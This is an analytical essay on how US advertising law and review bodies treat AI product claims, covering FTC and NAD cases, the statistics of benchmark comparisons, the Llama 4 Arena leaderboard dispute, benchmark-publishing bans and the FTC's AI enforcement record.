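The FTC then confused two of its own figures. Its press release gave 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. The FTC's figure for overall accuracy on general text is 74.5%, which is still far below 98.3%, so the error doesn't weaken the case against Workado.

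### Numbers that measure something else

A teacher who sees an AI detector advertised as "98% accurate" may think that a flagged essay is 98% likely to be AI-written. That conclusion can be wrong even if the detector is right 98% of the time, because the likelihood also depends on what share of the essays are AI-written.

Suppose that 10% of texts are AI-written and that the detector is right equally often on both kinds. If *a* is the share of texts that are AI-written and *p* is the share that the detector gets right, then the share of flagged texts that are AI-written is

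*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

If 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, a detector with 98% accuracy flags 98 of them, along with 18 of the 900 human-written texts. About 84% of the flagged texts are then AI-written, and 18 people face a false accusation. At 53% accuracy, the detector flags 53 AI-written texts and 423 human-written ones, so only about 11% of the flagged texts are AI-written, barely more than the 10% expected from picking texts at random.

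The second result makes Workado's detector look worse than it is, because the detector was probably not equally accurate on human and AI texts. If the FTC's two figures come from one test with equal numbers of each, which the complaint does not specify, the detector classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The last row of the table uses that estimate.

| Detector, with 1,000 texts of which 100 are AI-written | AI-written texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are AI-written |
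|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 98% of both kinds | 98 | 18 | About 84% |
| Right on 53% of both kinds | 53 | 423 | About 11% |
| Right on 53% of AI texts and 96% of human texts | 53 | 38 | About 58% |

An honest seller would publish both error rates, since the teacher cannot work out what a flag means from a single accuracy figure. The FTC did not accuse Workado of implying that a flag was 98% reliable. But under its policy statement, the FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for any reasonable reading of their claims, and the teacher's reading seems reasonable.

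A company can also count the wrong thing when it describes its training data. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

NAD, the advertising industry's review body, examined claims for the Horizon baby monitor in December 2025. BBB National Programs (2025) reports that Horizon's internal tests and demonstration videos showed about 89% accuracy at detecting laughter and 78% at detecting crying. NAD found the testing too limited to support the claims as they appeared. The camera also had to be within a certain distance of the baby, with the baby in the frame, and Horizon had not told parents this. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* adds that NAD mentioned a small sample and seemed concerned that it had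 not seen the method behind the motion tests.

Horizon had also advertised that movement alerts would "ensure" a baby's safety and let parents "rest easy". Its tests showed that the alerts were right about 90% of the time. Those tests measured the accuracy of the alerts, not the safety of the baby, and NAD recommended that Horizon drop the safety language. Parents who believe the safety claim may stop checking the crib, which makes the alerts' errors more serious.

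### Models that change after the test

The advertiser won the closest decision on this problem. In March 2026, NAD reviewed CryAssist, a feature of Dorel's bassinets that uses AI to sort a baby's cries into categories such as hungry, gassy or sleepy. NAD looked at the data the developer used to train the model, how the model performed on new data, and whether it still worked inside the product on sale, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*.

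Dorel had evidence on all three. BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026) describes published, peer-reviewed research on the model and separate evidence from the devices. The model distinguished between types of cries with about 92% accuracy, in line with earlier research, and remained as accurate once Dorel had built it into the bassinets. Babies can't confirm why they cried, so this figure depends on how accurately the test recordings were labeled. Still, Dorel had tested the product it was selling, and it cautiously claimed that the feature tells parents what the baby "might" want.

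A company that builds its service on another developer's model may get a new version every few months, and each update can make some answers better and others worse. If the company keeps "resolves 80% of tickets" on its home page after an update, it is making that claim about a model it has not tested. Workado's order would forbid this, because it requires Workado to have timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. The general rule suggests the same for other companies, though it doesn't set a date when a test expires.

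### Copilot: feeling productive

Microsoft advertised its Copilot assistant for office software with figures from a study of workplace users. After six weeks, 67% said they were more productive, rising to 70% at ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division found that the study showed users' perception of productivity and was not "a good fit" for an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported*, 2025).

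Microsoft had some defense, since nobody disputed that its claim reported what users said. But it used the figures to advertise productivity and return on investment, and a manager deciding whether to buy Copilot for 500 people wants to know how much more work they will finish. People may also feel faster because a draft appears in seconds, and overlook the half hour they spend correcting it. Microsoft could have measured Copilot's effect by timing employees on the same tasks with and without it.

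Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations. NAD accepted Microsoft's evidence for several other claims, including those about how Copilot summarizes documents and drafts text. These claims describe what the software does on the screen, so they are much easier to prove than claims about how it affects a working day.

### SafelyYou: 143,000 falls and no proof

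SafelyYou sells cameras and AI software that detect falls in assisted living and memory care homes. It claimed that the system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". When NAD questioned its advertising, the company produced an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, along with peer-reviewed publications and economic modeling. In August 2026, NAD recommended that SafelyYou discontinue or modify the claim. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* points out that the company had acknowledged in its own report that its data allowed "no causal attribution".

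A large amount of data could not solve this. A home that buys fall-detection cameras may also hire more night staff, or may have bought the cameras because its managers were already worried about falls. If falls then decline, the home's records cannot show how much of the decline the cameras caused. SafelyYou could measure the cameras' effect by installing the system in a randomly chosen half of its new homes and comparing falls across the two halves before equipping the rest.

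Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* stresses a different gap, that the studies did not separate the AI's effect from that of the caregivers who used its information to change residents' care. This gap seems less damaging, because the cameras can't catch a falling resident and a home buys them so that its staff will respond. The buyer needs to know whether homes whose staff use the system do better than similar homes without it.

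NAD also accepted a similar-sounding claim. SafelyYou may say that its system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%", and related emergency-room visits by 80%, in the communities it serves. Kilpatrick attributes the different result to the limit to communities SafelyYou serves. But "reduce" is a causal word in both claims, and limiting a claim to existing customers doesn't show that the product caused their improvement. Based on the published summaries, NAD's distinction is hard to defend. "Falls dropped by 40% in the homes that use our system" would have been safer.

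BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that NAD found the evidence supported SafelyYou's claim to detect falls "with over 99% accuracy", but wanted the company to disclose that the figure came from a single study.

Kami Vision, another seller of fall-detection cameras, had claimed very high accuracy and fewer false alarms. During NAD's inquiry it agreed to drop the claims permanently, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026). This protects future customers, but NAD never ruled on the claims, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether Kami Vision had weak evidence or just did not want to argue.

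### Is the standard too vague?

Advertisers have long worried about unclear legal requirements. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the Duke Law Journal, reports that when Congress debated extending the FTC's powers in 1936, a senator feared that well-meaning people would not know how to comply with a ban on unfair practices. The note also quotes Robert Pitofsky, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, who admired the flexibility of Section 5 and joked that "if it were any vaguer it would probably be unconstitutional".

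AI makes the complaint stronger. One of the Pfizer factors is how much evidence experts consider reasonable. Speech recognition experts have long measured errors, but experts agree much less on how to test an assistant that plans a business trip. A company cannot look up how many trips it should test, or how old the results may be when the model behind the assistant changes every quarter. Settlements give some guidance, but they bind only the company that signed, and no judge has explained them.

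The argument against a precise rule is that it would be out of date almost at once. In 1914 Congress declined to define unfair practices because, as a House report put it, "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." If the FTC had written a list of approved tests in 2022, when Workado put its detector online, the list would have been of little use for agents that now work unattended for a day. Developers would also have trained their models to do well on the listed tests.

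A company also has more control over its burden than the complaint suggests, because it writes the claim that the evidence has to match. Workado could lawfully have advertised its detector as about 98% accurate on research summaries written by ChatGPT, though it would have sold fewer subscriptions.

This answer works less well for general-purpose assistants. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything people ask a chatbot, so a developer who advertises one as "accurate" has no obvious test to run. The developer can still name a particular test and its conditions, but small companies would benefit from a few worked examples of what the FTC considers enough evidence.

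## Comparisons with rivals and the use of benchmarks

Developers of general-purpose assistants usually publish tables comparing their models' scores on public tests, called benchmarks, with those of rival models. These tables contain comparative claims, which are statements that a product equals or beats a rival's. American law treats such claims favorably, while European law allows them only if they meet a list of conditions.

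### Naming a rival

In 1979 the FTC issued a policy statement on comparative advertising, partly because many industry codes seemed to discourage it. The agency said it encouraged advertisers to name competitors, provided they make the basis of the comparison clear, because comparisons help buyers choose and push sellers to improve. An advertiser may disparage a rival's product if the criticism is true and not deceptive. The FTC also told the industry's review bodies not to demand stronger evidence for comparisons than for other claims. A developer that advertises "fewer coding errors than GPT-4o" therefore needs a reasonable basis, as it would for a claim about its own model alone, but it has to test both models to get one.

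Leaving out a rival's name gives an advertiser little protection. PetIQ advertised that its flea collar lasted two months longer than "competing collars". It did not name Elanco's Seresto collar, which lasts eight months, as long as PetIQ's. DWT's *Stay ADvised* (2026) reports that NAD decided shoppers would still think of Seresto, because PetIQ marketed its collar as the cheaper alternative to it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that claims to outperform "leading assistants" is probably making a claim about ChatGPT.

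The comparison should also be between similar products. A developer that compares its most expensive model with a rival's free one without telling readers can mislead them even if both scores are correct.

Comparisons also go out of date. In a dispute between two sellers of beet supplements, NAD held that a company claiming to be "#1" must keep its supporting data current. The seller had let some citations lapse but kept the claim, because newer figures still put it first. AI developers cannot count on newer results still favoring them, since their rivals release new models every few months. A launch post with a benchmark table that names the exact versions and the test date can remain online as a record, but the same table on a current product page becomes a new claim about the rival's current models.

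A company that writes "tests show our model makes fewer errors" has made an establishment claim. In an ordinary Lanham Act suit, a rival has to prove the advertised claim false, which usually means running its own tests. Against an establishment claim, the rival can win by proving that the advertiser's tests do not show what the advertiser said. Castrol won this way in 1992 against Quaker State, which had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. Quaker State's oil reached the engine parts sooner, but that did not reduce wear, because oil left over from the previous drive was already protecting the parts.

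### Bayer v. Johnson & Johnson

Test-based claims are hard to prove false, as the German drug company Bayer found in April 2026. Its American competitor Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had compared the medical records of 1,460 men who started treatment for advanced prostate cancer on its drug Erleada with those of 287 who started on Bayer's Nubeqa. After 24 months, about 92% of the Erleada patients and just under 86% of the Nubeqa patients were alive, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bayer falls short in bid to block J&J's survival claims*. J&J announced a 51% lower risk of death with Erleada. Bayer asked a federal court in Manhattan to stop the campaign, but Judge Dale Ho refused, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. judge rejects Bayer bid to block Johnson & Johnson* (2026).

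The study did not assign patients to drugs at random. Bayer argued that doctors at the time mostly prescribed Nubeqa outside its approved use, and would have done so mainly for frail patients who could not risk Erleada's side effects and would have died sooner on either drug. Tushnet's *Bayer can't enjoin J&J's cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* explains why this argument failed. Bayer's experts admitted that they had no data showing the Nubeqa patients were sicker. J&J's expert calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the whole result only if it made patients 350% more likely both to receive Nubeqa and to die, and Bayer did not rebut this. Bayer also attacked the study's data sources and main statistic, but had used both in its own research.

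The judge was more critical of J&J's wording. Like SafelyYou's claim to reduce falls, "reduces" implied causation, which old records generally cannot establish. He thought "associated with a reduction" would have been more apt. But he did not find "reduces" literally false, because J&J was addressing doctors and stated at least 14 times in its press release that the study used real-world data. He did not decide whether the *ONY* decision, which protects accurately described research, required Bayer to prove fraud. Bayer would have lost even under the easier standard of showing severe defects in the study.

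An AI developer that wants to stop a rival from using its launch benchmark table should therefore rerun the tests before suing. Complaining that a benchmark might be unrepresentative repeats Bayer's argument, and is less convincing from a company that quotes the same benchmark in its own launches. Unlike Bayer, which could not repeat two years of cancer treatment, the developer can often repeat a rival's test within days.

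J&J's defense would also be weaker if an AI company used it. Doctors know that a 51% relative reduction can correspond to a gap of six percentage points. Many chatbot subscribers would not know this, and few will read a technical appendix. The ruling was only preliminary, so it did not settle whether J&J's claim was true.

### Choosing the tests

A developer chooses which benchmarks to include in its own comparison table. If its model beats rivals on eight of thirty benchmarks, it may publish only those eight, and every number will be correct.

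In medical AI, several companies can truthfully cite a study that they won. AusDoc's *Irredeemable flaws* describes a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 that used 500 exam questions, 500 clinical scenarios and 100 real queries from clinicians. General models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialist tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the study, JMIR reports. Another study that year put OpenEvidence ahead on all five measures. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, each study drew its "real queries" from users of the other side's product. iatroX has its own medical AI tool to promote, but if it is right, a hospital can learn little from either result about how the tools would handle its own doctors' questions.

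Two companies can each claim to lead the same benchmark. In July 2026, researchers released a new version of NOHARM, which tests whether AI advice could harm patients. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Doximity's assistant came first in a group that included OpenEvidence and two general models. A day earlier, AMBOSS (2026) had announced that its assistant surpassed every other clinical AI in the benchmark, including Doximity's. Both statements may be accurate, since Lazarus does not mention AMBOSS, but a doctor who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of the field.

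### Tools, effort and leaked questions

A model's benchmark score can depend on whether it has web search and how much computing it uses per question. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics competition. Grok's top score came from letting it answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. The chart left out o3-mini's score under the same method, and o3-mini at its high setting did better than Grok 3 on first attempts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, which would not be a defense under Section 5.

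Advertisers should print the model settings beside each score. Arena, which runs the best-known public ranking of models, now lists different effort settings of one model as separate entries, such as claude-opus-5.5-high and claude-opus-5.5-max, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Advertisers should also check which setting their customers get, because a score at maximum effort is poor evidence of how the default version performs.

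Because many benchmarks are public and developers train on text from the web, a model may have memorized the answers and can score well without being able to solve similar problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because of this contamination. Other developers' scores kept circulating, and Inside Job's *Q1 2026 model scorecard* (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leading the generally available models, with OpenAI's score missing. A claim by Google that its model "leads SWE-bench" might have been literally true, but it would have given buyers no information about OpenAI's models. Once a developer has reason to think that a test has leaked, it will find it much harder to argue that the score is a reasonable basis for a claim about new problems.

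### When a two-point lead means nothing

Suppose a model answers 74% of 500 benchmark questions correctly, a rival answers 72%, and the first developer announces that its model "outperforms" the second. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, each on *n* independent questions, it is

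√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

If a developer's model scores 74% and a rival's scores 72% on a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of the two-point difference is √(0.74 × 0.26/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/500), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 3.5 points in the rival's favor to 7.5 points in the developer's, so this test alone does not support the claim "outperforms". To support it, the developer would need a lead of about 5.5 points, or the same two-point lead on roughly 3,800 questions.

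This calculation can be too strict if both models answer the same questions, because they may miss mostly the same ones. The developer's ten-question lead might consist of 15 questions that only its model got right and 5 that only the rival did. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 25, so the developer would have some evidence that its model is better. If the split were 60 to 50, the developer would have almost none. Both splits produce the same two percentages, so the developer needs to keep the results for each question.

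The *Nature Medicine* study found a gap of this size between OpenEvidence, which scored 89.6% on the exam questions, and UpToDate, which scored 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The difference is six questions, well within the standard error of about two points. Gemini scored 97.4%, about five standard errors above OpenEvidence, so chance is a very poor explanation for its lead.

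Repeated testing can also raise a developer's best score by chance. If equally good versions of a model average 72%, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will score about 75% on average. A developer that publishes only its best run can therefore appear to lead a rival whose model is equally good. Daniel Nadler, chief executive of Doximity's competitor OpenEvidence, raised a related objection to Doximity's result when he told Fortune that rigorous studies do not let AIs "with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. Although he was criticizing a competitor, a re-test on questions a system has already seen would be bad evidence.

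### Llama 4 and the leaderboards

Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings. A model rated *d* points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

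Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its launch text, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, called the Maverick model "the best multimodal model in its class", claimed that it beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks, and cited an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". People could not download that version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests between models, in which the customized model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

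Meta had a partial defense, because Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental", as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But it did not tell readers that the rating belonged to a different model from the free one. That omission matters more in advertising law, because a reader of a launch post would probably assume that the scores describe the product being launched. Dorel could show NAD that its cry detector worked as tested in the bassinets on sale, but Meta could not have shown that the free model had earned the 1417 rating.

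In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*). He was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what Arena had already shown.

Also in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Arena let developers test several versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. If each variant's measured rating contains some random error, the highest rating will on average exceed the typical one, even if all the variants are equally good. To check this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069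 and 1052, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the two ratings were within each other's margins of error and that any developer could test privately. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrank as new votes came in. It also objected that the much larger gain in the researchers' simulation depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread. This objection has merit, since Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

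Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena relies on developers to submit their models. Advertisers can leave most of the dispute aside, because Arena's own defense gives them reason for caution. If identical models can land 17 points and four places apart by chance, then "#1 on Arena" with a lead of a few points does not establish that a model is better.

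Arena has since tightened its rules. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began marking the rating of any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after release. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard. A developer that wants a rating listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. An earlier version of the rules, dated April 2026, let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) for that test, but the current version doesn't mention this.

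These rules deal fairly well with what Meta did. They do less to prevent developers from picking the best of many variants, because developers may still test several privately and Arena still sends them the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time.

### Contracts that forbid publishing results

A misleading benchmark table is easier to expose when customers can publish their own tests, but some software contracts forbid this. Lawyers call such terms "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. Oracle responded by banning customers from publishing benchmarks.

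ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* records a similar clause, as of July 2026, in the terms of Luma AI, which makes AI video-generation tools. The site labels this type of clause common and lists 281 of 352 platforms as using it. But it also counts more than 4,200 such provisions, about 15 per platform, so the category must cover much more than benchmark bans.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025 and found substantial variation. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any of the five forbids customers from publishing test results. Researchers frequently publish such results, and the NOHARM and *Nature Medicine* teams both reported errors by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Amazon's cloud terms have long let customers publish benchmarks if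 they include enough detail for others to repeat the test, and Amazon may then test the customer's products in return.

A ban on publishing benchmark results may also be hard to enforce. In 2003 a New York court ordered the antivirus company Network Associates to stop telling customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. Since 2016, the federal Consumer Review Fairness Act has voided standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews, and it expressly covers a "performance assessment". The Act would probably protect an engineer who tests a chatbot on a personal subscription, but probably not a corporation with a negotiated contract. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that users regularly break AI companies' terms of use. Still, a small testing firm that depends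 on access to a model may obey a clause it could defeat in court.

### "The best model in the world"

NAD has recently ruled on several very similar claims. It treated "World's Best-Smelling Sunscreen" as puffery on a package, since people disagree about smells and nobody expects the seller to have compared every sunscreen in the world. NAD recommended changing the company's website, where the same words appeared directly above a five-star rating and a review count, because readers could take them as a summary of customer reviews.

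NAD was stricter with the slogan "the world's healthiest, and most convenient dog food". *It's A Dog Eat Dog World* (Seligman, 2026) explains that the seller had named two specific qualities and described three years' work and 17 test formulas alongside the slogan. NAD therefore treated the slogan as a factual claim. It recommended dropping the slogan because the seller had no head-to-head tests showing that its food beat 85% of the market.

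"The best model in the world" is likely puffery on a billboard with no other text, since it does not say best at what. The same phrase above a benchmark table becomes a claim that tests show the model is superior. "The best coding model in the world" is more specific, so it needs evidence in more settings. A developer could cover 85% of the market by testing a handful of rivals, since a few companies dominate it. Choosing tests that represent what buyers mean by "best" would be harder.

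Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use", above a table of scores. It reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 77.9% for OpenAI's strongest coding model. The test has 500 problems, so by the formula above the standard error of that three-point gap is about 2.6 points. Other rows in the table gave the claim more support, though rivals scored higher on some tests, such as graduate-level science questions. The SWE-bench result alone would have supported a narrower claim, such as "the highest score we know of on SWE-bench Verified as of today".

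## The FTC's AI cases and the claims it has left alone

The FTC has brought no case over a table of benchmark scores. Most of its cases about AI claims since September 2024 concern schemes that promised buyers an easy income, and the rest concern products such as weapon scanners and a "robot lawyer". The table lists the cases that have ended in an order, except Workado's. The sums come from the agency's announcements and orders.

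In the first seven rows, the judgments are far larger than the amounts the defendants will pay. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* against FBA Machine is typical. Both sides agreed to a judgment of $15,768,702.41, the amount the FTC said customers had lost. Banks, PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to hand over the money they had frozen, and a receiver could sell a property in Florida, paying the lenders and his own costs first. The order suspends the rest, but the owner owes the full amount at once if he lied about his finances.

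| Company and year of settlement or final order | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Judgment or agreed sum | Money or assets to hand over | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecommerce Empire Builders, 2025 | An "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" earning $10,000 a month | The profits never materialized | $9.8 million, partly suspended | Rental properties, luxury watches, account balances; no total given | Ban on selling business opportunities |
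| Ascend Ecom, 2025 | "Cutting edge" AI tools bring thousands of dollars a month | Nearly all buyers missed out; losses of at least $25 million | $25 million, partly suspended | Bank balances, property proceeds; no total given | Same ban, plus business coaching |
| Ecom Genie, 2025 | Income from online stores, with AI in the pitch | Deceptive earnings claims | Nearly $14 million, partly suspended | About $1.7 million in cash, plus real estate and other property | Same ban |
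| FBA Machine, 2025 | Guaranteed income from stores using AI-powered software | Buyers rarely earned it | $15.77 million, partly suspended | Frozen accounts, property proceeds; no total given | Same ban; no false AI claims |
| Click Profit, 2025 | Guaranteed "passive income" from stores using advanced AI | False claims about earnings, AI and ties to brands such as Nike | $13.6 million and $7.3 million against separate groups, partly suspended | Cash, real estate, personal property; no total given | Same ban; no false AI claims |
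| Growth Cave, 2026 | AI software does nearly all the work of running an online course | Users did much of it by hand; income promises were false | $48.6 million, partly suspended | $78,000 from two defendants, plus proceeds from a house, cars and investments | Same ban, plus credit repair; no false AI claims |
| Air AI, 2026 | Conversational AI replaces customer service staff and earns buyers large sums | False claims about performance, earnings and refunds | $18 million, largely suspended | $50,000 | Same ban |
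| DoNotPay, 2025 | "The world's first robot lawyer" | No test against a human lawyer | $193,000 | $193,000 | Notice to past subscribers; evidence for any comparison with a lawyer |
| Evolv, 2024 | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops | None announced | None announced | Some schools may cancel contracts; no false performance claims |
| IntelliVision, 2025 | Face recognition with top accuracy and no gender or racial bias | No adequate evidence | None announced | None announced | Reliable testing before accuracy or bias claims |
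| accessiBe, 2025 | Plug-in makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | It did not; some "independent" reviews were not independent | $1 million | $1 million | Evidence for compliance claims |
| Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, 2026 | AI targets ads using overheard conversations | The service used no voice data | $930,000 | $930,000 | No false claims about features, consent or targeting |

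### Schemes with AI in the sales pitch

The seven judgments against the income schemes total roughly $150 million. The sellers of actual products agreed to pay a combined total of about $2.1 million.

In most of the schemes, the income promises harmed customers more than the AI claims did. The FTC would have had a case against FBA Machine and Click Profit even if neither had mentioned AI. FBA Machine started in 2021 as Passive Scaling. According to the FTC, the owner renamed the business when customers demanded refunds and sued, and the new marketing mentioned "AI-powered" tools. Click Profit advertised an "AI supercomputer" (Mondaq's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*). The FTC also accused it of threatening customers and using illegal contract terms to suppress honest reviews.

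The sums recovered vary widely. The FTC (2025) collected about 12% of the Ecom Genie judgment in cash alone. It gave no total value for the assets it took from the sellers of Ecommerce Empire Builders and Ascend Ecom, or for most of what FBA Machine gave up.

Growth Cave and Air AI made claims about what software could do. Growth Cave said its GrowthBox software would automate nearly 100% of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to customers. The FTC announced that one of Growth Cave's two chief executives must sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari.

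Air AI sold small businesses a talking system that would supposedly replace their customer service staff, along with licenses that buyers could profit from. The FTC (2025) sued the company and its three owners in Arizona. ConsumerAffairs reported that some customers allegedly lost as much as $250,000. Under the settlement, the FTC collects $50,000 for all customers, less than 0.3% of the judgment. The rest is suspended because the defendants said they could not pay. The permanent ban on selling business opportunities does little for these customers, though it may protect future ones.

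### Sellers of real products

DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe and Workado all sold products that worked to some degree, so the FTC had to show a gap between the claim and the product. The gap was wide in some cases, such as DoNotPay's offer to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC made DoNotPay notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

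Evolv's claims had the most serious consequences. More than 800 American schools used its scanners, which the company said would detect all weapons and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and sort harmless items by hand, roughly as they would with ordinary metal detectors.

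The settlement announcement mentions no payment. Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. For a school in a multi-year contract, that option may be worth more than a small refund, but a school that has already trained its guards on the scanners may not use it.

The FTC did not require IntelliVision to pay either, as far as its announcement shows. The company now needs reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. AccessiBe did have to pay $1 million, which the FTC said it might use for refunds when it announced the proposed settlement. The company had claimed that its plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main standard for making sites usable by disabled people. The FTC also objected that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent when they were not.

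Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, is the most prominent business in the table. It told advertisers that people had "opted in" to having their conversations overheard, meaning they had accepted an app's terms of service. The FTC accused Cox of falsely claiming it could listen in, and said that accepting the terms was not consent and that the service would have broken Section 5 if it had worked as advertised. Cox's lawyers already held the settlement money in escrow when the order was issued, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, so in this case the payment should match the announced sum.

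### Why the FTC reversed the Rytr case

Rytr's writing assistant had an option for testimonials and reviews that turned a few generic words into a detailed customer review. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the details were unrelated to what the subscriber had typed, so the review would almost certainly be false if posted. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, under a doctrine that makes a supplier liable for equipping someone else to deceive. It also alleged that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

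On 22 December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr, citing the administration's AI policy (Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026)). According to DiResta, the commissioners found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known that its users would break the law. They concluded that the complaint described no violation of Section 5, and that without a violation the order burdened innovation for no benefit. They relied on Andrew Ferguson's 2024 dissent, in which he warned that the original theory could turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers".

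The Rytr decision does not help a company that advertises a false accuracy figure, because nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating. Its subscribers paid for a review generator and got one, and the people it put at risk were shoppers who might later read the reviews. According to the FTC, DoNotPay misled its own subscribers, who paid for something like a lawyer and did not get it.

The older doctrine also still applies where a supplier provides the deceptive sales material. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works faced a means-and-instrumentalities charge for giving Cox marketing that misled Cox's customers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes this as a traditional use of the doctrine that the Rytr decision had approved.

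The FTC was arguably too generous to Rytr. A tool that invents the details of a customer's experience has few honest uses, and a subscriber who generates ten thousand reviews has probably not bought that many products. The commissioners could have asked whether Rytr had noticed such use. But that dispute is about a toolmaker's responsibility for its users. The FTC announced no similar reversal of any order in the table through July 2026.

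### No case against a leading developer

The FTC's announcements since January 2025 include no case against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI over claims about what a model can do, and no such case is publicly known as of December 2026. The agency quoted slogans from three of these companies in its proposed accuracy policy but accused none of them of breaking the law.

Two other FTC matters concerned possible harm to chatbot users, particularly young ones. In January 2025 the agency referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. That September it opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions and sent questions to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company.

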